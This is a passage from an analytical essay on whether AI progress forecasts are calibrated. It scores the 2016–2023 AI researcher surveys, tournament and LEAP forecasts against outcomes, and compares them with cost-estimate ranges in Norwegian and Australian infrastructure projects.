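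Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. That would explain why a group that put middling tasks five to ten years away looked prescient in 2016 and foolish in 2022. The typical forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, half the six years between them.

### Bringing the 2016 forecasts up to date

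Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, independently graded the first survey and judged that 10 milestones had been met by February 2023. The forecasts had implied about nine. Levermore was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. Much depends on the judge. For example, Alexander counted high school essays as achieved in 2023, while Levermore did not, and a history teacher later gave one of ChatGPT's essays 5 out of 9.

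Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for a milestone that happened and 0 for one that did not. The respondents scored 0.21, where lower is better. Shifting all their dates 1.5 times further away would have given 0.26, and shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave 0.31. But a forecaster who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22, so the respondents' score is only weak evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. The method rounds their probabilities down, so their true score may be slightly better.

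The other half of the 2016 respondents estimated the chance that each milestone would be reached within ten years, which meant by mid-2026. Those chances add up to an expected 12.9 of the 32 milestones. No full grading for 2026 seems to exist, but a rough one is possible using the two gradings from 2023 and AI's record since then.

| Kind of milestone | Number | Expected by mid-2026 | Achieved by early 2023 | Feasible by mid-2026 |
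|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robots | 10 | 5.0 | 1 | At least 1 |
| All others | 22 | 7.9 | 9 or 10 | At least 12 |
| Total | 32 | 12.9 | 10 or 11 | At least 13 |

Levermore had not counted three of the 12. AI now writes good school essays and translates the major languages at least as well as an untrained bilingual person. A lab whose models prove open conjectures could also match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students.

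The total of 13 is close to 12.9 because two errors cancel. Language, mathematics and programming tasks arrived sooner than the respondents expected, while game and robot tasks were well behind by 2023. Levermore noticed the same split. The other nine game and robot tasks need to be graded again, because robots have improved since 2023 and a lab might now beat Angry Birds easily if it tried.

The results differ for the half of the respondents who gave dates. The table below shows some of their median answers, in years from 2016.

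| Milestone | P10 | P50 | P90 | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2019 | Hit |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Not achieved by 2023 | Late miss, unless it was feasible |
| Write simple Python programs | 2019 | 2026 | 2036 | 2021 | Hit |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | Not achieved by 2023 | Needs grading |
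| Prove publishable theorems | 2026 | 2066 | 2106 | About 2026 | Undecided |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2031 | 2051 | 2071 | By 2026 | Early miss |

All but one of the 32 P10 dates have passed. The exception is the date for the Putnam milestone, which is certainly an early miss. Up to four other milestones may also be early misses. Three of these had P10 dates in 2026, and the fourth, the 3D video task, may have become feasible a year before anyone achieved it. One to five early misses is in line with the three that calibrated forecasters would expect.

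The later limits look worse. Nine P90 dates have passed, and by 2023 AI had achieved only four of those milestones. The other five were Angry Birds, StarCraft, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry and telephone banking. If the ranges were calibrated, about one of the nine milestones would miss its P90 date, and four or more would do so less than 1% of the time. So far we know only that no grader had seen the five achieved, but if at least four were still infeasible when their dates passed, those ranges ended too soon.

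### A hit 40 years from the median

The theorem milestone required AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". The median date of 2066 comes from the respondents who gave dates. The researchers also fitted a probability curve to the answers of each respondent in both halves of the survey, then averaged the curves and got a date of about 2059. The respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of reaching the milestone by 2026 at 5%.

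AI arguably reached this point in 2026. OpenAI alone reported about 230 full solutions to research problems in October. But people had posed many of the problems, so a strict judge could say AI has not yet shown that it can choose its own theorems.

The forecast's range began in mid-2026, ten years after the survey. If the task became feasible before then, the forecast missed by a few months; otherwise, it was a hit. Either way, the outcome came about 40 years before the median. An 80-year range can contain the outcome and still be of little use to a mathematics department deciding whom to train.

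The next two surveys gave earlier dates. Alexander gives the 2022 median as 2037. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Like the first paper, it used averaged curves, and it gave a 50% chance by 2045. Because the 2037 and 2045 figures come from different methods, the later date doesn't show that researchers had come to expect slower progress.

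The 2023 survey also asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The forecast was 27 years, or 2050. OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture met this description in July 2026, unless a judge counts the company's encouragement to the model as further input, so the forecast was about 24 years too late. A tester could find out whether this was also an early miss by calculating the P10 from the anonymised answers that Grace and colleagues have published.

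### The same event under two names

All three surveys also asked, in two ways, when AI would surpass people at everything. One group gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The surveys told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

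| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 2016 median dates for machines doing every task and machines doing every occupation were 77 years apart, though the two events are nearly the same. AI Impacts points out that the order is also illogical. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation of occupations should come first or at the same time.

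Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differed. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and these concrete examples may have made automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers. This misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, although the question said the opposite.

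The two versions of the question could give opposite test results. If machines surpassed people at everything in 2032, that would be after the P10 of 2027 for the 2023 respondents who considered tasks, and probably a hit. It would be five years before the P10 for those who considered occupations, and so an early miss. Either result would be weak evidence of what AI researchers believe, because many of them seem to have had no settled belief.

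Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a date or a probability. In 2023, respondents who gave dates put an even chance of machines surpassing people at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. For the 2016 milestones, the probabilities implied 12.9 successes by mid-2026 and the median dates implied at least 18. There are 13 known successes so far, so the group that gave probabilities looks well calibrated and the group that gave dates looks too optimistic. The researchers had assigned people to the two groups at random, so the difference comes from the question. Any claim that AI researchers were calibrated in 2016 therefore needs to specify which group it refers to.

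Questions about a measured result leave less room for interpretation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey in which both groups predicted the length of task that AI would complete with an 80% success rate in 2026. On 8 May, METR reported a length of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result was already within the range of the two groups' median predictions.

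### What one early event can show

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The models all failed the hardest problem, as *hurtling through 2026* mentions, but a gold medal does not require a perfect score.

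The tournament asked for the year of the first gold medal, so the two figures are most likely each group's probability that it would come by 2025. If so, the medal came before the P10 of both groups, and therefore earlier than either group's 80% range. Of the 90% ranges, only the superforecasters' missed it.

Someone who gives a probability of 2.3% to each of 43 events should expect about one of them to happen. The medal was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' figure as on the superforecasters', so a tester who had thought both figures equally credible should now put the odds at about 79 to 21 in favour of the experts'. That is useful evidence for choosing between the forecasters, but it is not enough to call either group calibrated or uncalibrated.

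Including the olympiad question also creates a selection effect. The Forecasting Research Institute averages it with the three benchmark questions that had resolved, and finds that superforecasters had given the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The benchmark questions had deadlines, so they would have resolved whatever the scores were. If no AI had won gold by mid-2025, the olympiad question would still have been open and would not have been in the average. Without it, the averages are 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts.

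The forecast about the Millennium Prize problems shows the same effect with a higher probability. Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of these problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. AI met the condition within a year, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge guided Claude's work on the proof, but the forecast required only substantial assistance from AI. The proof would not satisfy the stricter question in the 2023 survey.

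The median expert's forecast of 60% was neither right nor wrong, since it allowed for both outcomes. Someone who had said 90% would have given the event 1.5 times as much probability, which is weak evidence that they knew more. The ratio of 81% to 30% is 2.7 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still far from decisive.

The proof came 14 years before the deadline, but this doesn't show how far out the experts were, because they gave a probability only for that deadline. Two people who both said 60% could have had quite different years in mind. If an expert had spread the 60% evenly over the 15 years from 2026 to 2040, the chance for 2026 would have been only 4%, and the proof would count as a surprise. The survey did not include a question about 2026 alone, so nobody can score the experts on that year.

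A question like this can resolve "yes" at any time before the deadline, but it can't resolve "no" until 2040. Suppose the panel had given a 60% chance to each of ten such events, and three had happened by now. The only resolved forecasts would be those three, all "yes", so the experts would seem far too cautious. They would still be perfectly calibrated if three more events happened by 2040 and the other four did not.

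## What still differs when the scope is held fixed

Even when each forecast and its outcome refer to the same thing, AI forecasts differ from cost estimates in ways that could mislead anyone who compares their coverage. The most obvious difference is that people can influence a project's cost after the estimate is made.

### Managers can steer a cost into its range

A manager whose plant is heading for a cost above its P90 can bring the cost back within the range by dropping part of the design, such as a storage area. The estimate then counts as a hit, although it was no better than before.

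Norway plans for such cuts. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025), parliament's budget for a large project is normally the P85 minus the value of a reduction list, which ranks things the project could drop or simplify and gives the cost of each. The ministry expects the agency running the project to deliver it for less, normally the P50. When costs overrun, the ministry asks whether the people running the project have looked hard enough for savings, according to a presentation by one of its officials (Hanssen 2025, *The Norwegian state project model*).

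Cutting scope removes misses above the range, and spending leftover money on extras removes misses below it. Both raise coverage, so ranges that are too narrow can look calibrated. Steering might also help explain why the widths of the Norwegian ranges were uninformative, though this is only a guess. If managers work hardest on the riskiest projects, those projects may finish as close to their estimates as the safe ones.

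The reduction lists can't account for much of Norway's good coverage. *Reduction lists as tool for cost control in public building projects* (Olsson, 2016) studied 11 buildings and found that the lists were worth 2.7% of the budget on average, compared with 9.5% for contingency. Only two of the projects made any of the listed cuts. *Practical Use and Effects of Scope Reductions* (Økland and Olsson) found that six of 14 projects had made some.

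On these averages, a budget of 100 corresponds to a P50 of 90.5 and a P85 of 102.7. If costs are normally distributed, the budget is at roughly P79. Using the whole list whenever necessary would bring the projects between P79 and P85 within budget, or about six in every 100.

The same calculation makes Norway's 28 overruns in 111 projects look better. If the budgets were at P79 and nobody made any cuts, about 23 projects should have overrun, not 17. Chance would then produce 28 or more overruns about one time in six, if the projects were independent. But the calculation applies figures from a few buildings to roads, railways and computer systems, whose lists may have been longer or shorter.

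A tester can reverse a listed cut by adding its price back to the final cost, as with any other change of scope. The cuts that projects made are harder to reverse because they tended to be general reductions in quality. If a project used cheaper floors, for example, nobody may know what the better ones would have cost. The tester should not add back savings from ordinary good management, such as bargaining with suppliers, because the estimator was predicting the cost of a managed project.

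### AI companies push scores upwards

AI companies also influence the outcomes being forecast, but they have no budget to aim for and no reason to stop at the top of a forecaster's range. When a company trains its models for the skills a benchmark tests, a score below the range becomes less likely and a score above it more likely. This doesn't reduce coverage if forecasters allowed for the training, but if they didn't, it lowers coverage for ranges that would otherwise have been centred about right and raises it for ranges that would otherwise have been too high.

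Some evidence suggests that such effort changes the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. All three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, which companies had set out to improve. It found no speedup on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training had not concentrated on those conditions. Epoch AI warns that it could have missed a change because it had only about a year of earlier data for this measure.

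Companies can also influence a score without improving the released model. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard, and that it differed substantially from the version Meta released. They also note that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, an arrangement that became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it means that anyone forecasting the FrontierMath record was partly forecasting the behaviour of a company with unusual access to the test.

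Company staff who forecast their own company's milestones are much more like Norwegian project managers. If a milestone is running late, the company can move researchers onto it and finish inside the range. This raises coverage, but the hit is evidence that the company can deliver, and weaker evidence that its staff can foresee what AI will do. A tester should therefore record whether each forecaster could influence the outcome, and count the two groups separately.

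A whole industry can have the same effect. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving, and chipmakers then planned around it because any firm that fell behind would lose to its rivals. Sarma and colleagues report that Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Ranges centred on such a forecast would have excellent coverage as long as everyone kept to the plan.

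AI companies might agree to hold progress back. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits on how strong their models can be. Each company would cross a limit only after it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in the one Pachocki prefers. Under such limits, results might cluster just below each limit, much as costs can cluster just below a budget. Forecasters who knew the limit could give narrow ranges and still be right. For those who made their forecasts before the agreement, results might fall below their ranges.

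### Overconfident or insincere

A sponsor who wants a railway approved may state a cost they know is too low. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation and distinguishes it from optimism bias, in which planners deceive themselves. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?* repeats his example of the Sydney Opera House, which cost 15 times its original estimate. On this account, its promoters deliberately gave a low figure to get quick approval.

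Staff at AI companies have reasons to forecast faster or slower progress than they expect. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and that researchers at the leading companies have an incentive to emphasise how much AI contributes to their work. They also say that companies may be reluctant to share measurements of AI's contribution, partly because they worry about regulation and their reputations. Those worries could also lead staff to understate the progress they expect. These incentives don't show that any particular forecast was insincere.

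A coverage test can't show whether forecasters believed the ranges they published. Suppose two researchers each publish 80% ranges for the same ten milestones, and four of each researcher's ranges contain the actual date. One believed the ranges, while the other privately expected most of the milestones to come later but wanted to impress investors. Both get the same score because the test uses only the published ranges and what happened.

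A person who shades every forecast to please an audience will miss mostly on one side, so one-sided misses are slight evidence of shading. An honest optimist will also miss mostly on one side, and Flyvbjerg accepts that the two explanations lead to the same errors.

The psychology that Flyvbjerg relies on weakens the argument that honest professionals would have learned from their mistakes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that errors of judgement remain compelling even to people who know about them. The software developers, for example, stayed overconfident after seeing the true figure for every task, even though they were in an experiment and had nothing to gain from giving narrow ranges.

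Changing the incentive while keeping the question the same would give better evidence. Flyvbjerg expects misrepresentation to matter most where political and organisational pressure is high, and optimism to matter most where it is low. A tester could therefore collect anonymous ranges from a company's staff, keep them sealed until the outcomes are known, and compare them with the same group's public ranges. If the sealed ranges were well calibrated and the public ones were too early, overconfidence would be a poor explanation for the public ones. Scoring rules that reward honest ranges help less than they appear to, because a small prize for accuracy can't outweigh the value of an employee's shares in the company.

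A reader who only wants to know how far to trust a published range can often ignore the forecaster's motive. If a company's 80% ranges have contained 50% of outcomes, the reader should widen the next one. This correction is less reliable with insincere forecasters, who may exaggerate more once they learn that readers discount what they say. Norway's public authorities also changed their behaviour, and began to overestimate costs after outside reviews started.

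### Ranges taken from finished projects

Cost engineers can build a range without trusting anyone's judgement about the new project. In reference class forecasting, which draws on Kahneman and Tversky's work, they find a group of similar finished projects, work out how those projects' outcomes were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution.

Kahneman illustrated the idea with a team he belonged to, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, one member, an expert in curriculum development, said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years.

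A cost forecaster usually collects past overruns. The rail projects Flyvbjerg studied overran by 44.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points. If the overruns followed a normal distribution, the middle 80% would run from about 5% below the estimate to 94% above it. A new railway estimated at $100 million would get a range of $95 million to $194 million. A planner who accepted a one-in-five chance of exceeding the budget would set it at $177 million. Real overruns don't follow a normal distribution, so a careful forecaster takes the limits from the sorted list of past overruns.

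The list has to be long enough for that. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?* reports 58 rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data, which leaves only about six beyond each end of an 80% range. It adds that a single country may never build enough nuclear power plants, or other rare projects, to support the statistics. Flyvbjerg concedes that the method may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the past, and that comparable projects are harder to choose when the technology is new.

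The method's record is also mixed. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?* examined 52 Australian road projects whose estimators had combined past data with fixed contingency percentages. These projects were more likely to finish under budget than projects that used fixed percentages alone, but their estimating errors varied about as much. So the past data seem to have raised the estimates without making them more precise. The Sydney water projects, which used risk workshops, had more accurate estimates than either group, although that sample left out projects with many significant scope changes.

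A forecaster could set a range for an AI benchmark in this way by collecting the one-year gains on earlier benchmarks that started from a similar score. The scores would need to come from the same version of each test, run in the same way. Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from past events but gave up because the data were not good enough. Few records linked a system's capabilities to the resources behind it, and many of the results came from the same few sources. Benchmark results also tend to surprise people in the same years, so 30 benchmarks from a single year provide little evidence of how often a surprising year occurs. Large language models have been around for less than a decade, which is too short a period to learn what a one-in-ten year looks like.

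Epoch AI's method comes closest to what is needed. It fits a curve to the early results, predicts the later ones, then adds one more result and repeats. Epoch AI used the errors to choose between eight kinds of curve, but a forecaster could sort the same errors and take P10 and P90 from them. This would give a range for forecasts about six months ahead, the distance Epoch AI chose as its main test. The earliest of these predictions starts in January 2024, so the errors cover little more than two years.

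### When the rate of progress changes

Reference class forecasting works only if the future resembles the past. This is a fair assumption for transport projects, whose overruns have persisted for decades. An estimator can therefore expect the next railway to overrun about as much as earlier ones did.

The pace of AI progress has been much less steady. Epoch AI found that progress on its three measures sped up when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a later acceleration in an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models. The largest change is in a measure of OpenAI's models that Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

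| Measure | When the rate changed | New rate compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, length of tasks, and mathematics | 2024, with reasoning models | About 2 to 3 times |
| WeirdML V2 | No change found | – |
| Index of Anthropic's benchmark scores | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in seven months as it did in the previous four years.

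A forecaster in January 2026 who used 2022 to 2025 as the reference class for the coming year's fall in loss would have set the upper limit too low. If the new rate lasts until the end of December, the fall will be more than six times the earlier yearly average, and no sensible use of the earlier figures would have produced a limit that high.

It is less clear what the finding means for forecasts of what AI can do. As Kaplan explains, pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Models improved rapidly on benchmarks in that time, so the slow fall in loss didn't mean slow progress overall. Mowshowitz also mentions a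 concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of unseen text is small.

The broader indexes have not shown a similar jump in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, reports that METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. A forecaster who had multiplied the expected benchmark gains by seven would have been badly wrong.

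The new rate may not last either. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep section of the curve is a single catch-up, and a range based on it would predict too much progress for 2027. The changes in benchmark indexes might also be easier to explain than they look. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in late 2026, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, once, and at different times. Anthropic's speed-up could then be the same switch to reasoning models, a year later. According to EconoTimes, METR thinks that help from AI probably caused much of the speed-up, but has no decisive evidence.

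On any of these readings, a range has to allow for a change in the rate of progress. It may be better to collect past forecasting errors than past rates, because the errors already include times when a change in rate surprised forecasters. For example, Hypermind's forecast for MATH in 2022 would contribute an error of nearly 38 points.

A coverage test can be run without a good reference class, because it doesn't depend on how the forecaster arrived at the range. But the lack of a reference class limits what can be concluded from the result. The respondents whose 80% ranges contained 81% of outcomes for 2025 were forecasting a single year. If progress in 2027 is twice as fast, or half as fast, the same people forecasting in the same way could do much worse.

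### From next year's score to a distant event

Sarma and colleagues doubt that testing benchmark forecasts will show whom to believe about more distant events, though many people want to test them for that reason. They argue that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a system will score above 90% on MMLU by a certain year but badly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence in general. Nobody can check the second skill directly, because the event hasn't happened. The review also cites a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

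The organisers of the 2022 persuasion tournament compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with the same person's estimates of long-term risks to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

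The tournament gives no reason to trust a good short-term forecaster about the distant future, but it doesn't show that short-term skill is useless there. It compares short-term accuracy with long-term beliefs, because nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are right. If skill did carry over, accurate forecasters might tend to agree with one another about the long term, and the tournament found no sign of that. But skilled people can also disagree when there is little evidence. The 38 questions were also a weak test of skill. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which helps explain why individual forecasters failed to beat a simple trend rule.

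Testers could check AI forecasts separately at each distance into the future, as cost engineers do with each estimate class. A forecaster would give ranges for the same measured quantity one, two, four and eight years ahead, and the tester would calculate coverage at each distance, using many quantities and several starting years. If coverage of 80% ranges were 80% after one year, 70% after two and 50% after four, readers would have good reason to distrust the eight-year ranges long before they resolved. Steady coverage at the first three distances would make the eight-year ranges more believable, though a change in the rate of progress could still make them wrong. The LEAP experts have already forecast scores on the same programming benchmark for both 2026 and 2030.

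This would not help with vague events. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for more concrete ones, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, or automating more than half of AI research, though forecasters would still need to agree on how to measure that share. Another option is to name a judge, as the tournament did in one question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question will have a clear answer, but it will partly test how well people can predict what Bostrom will say.
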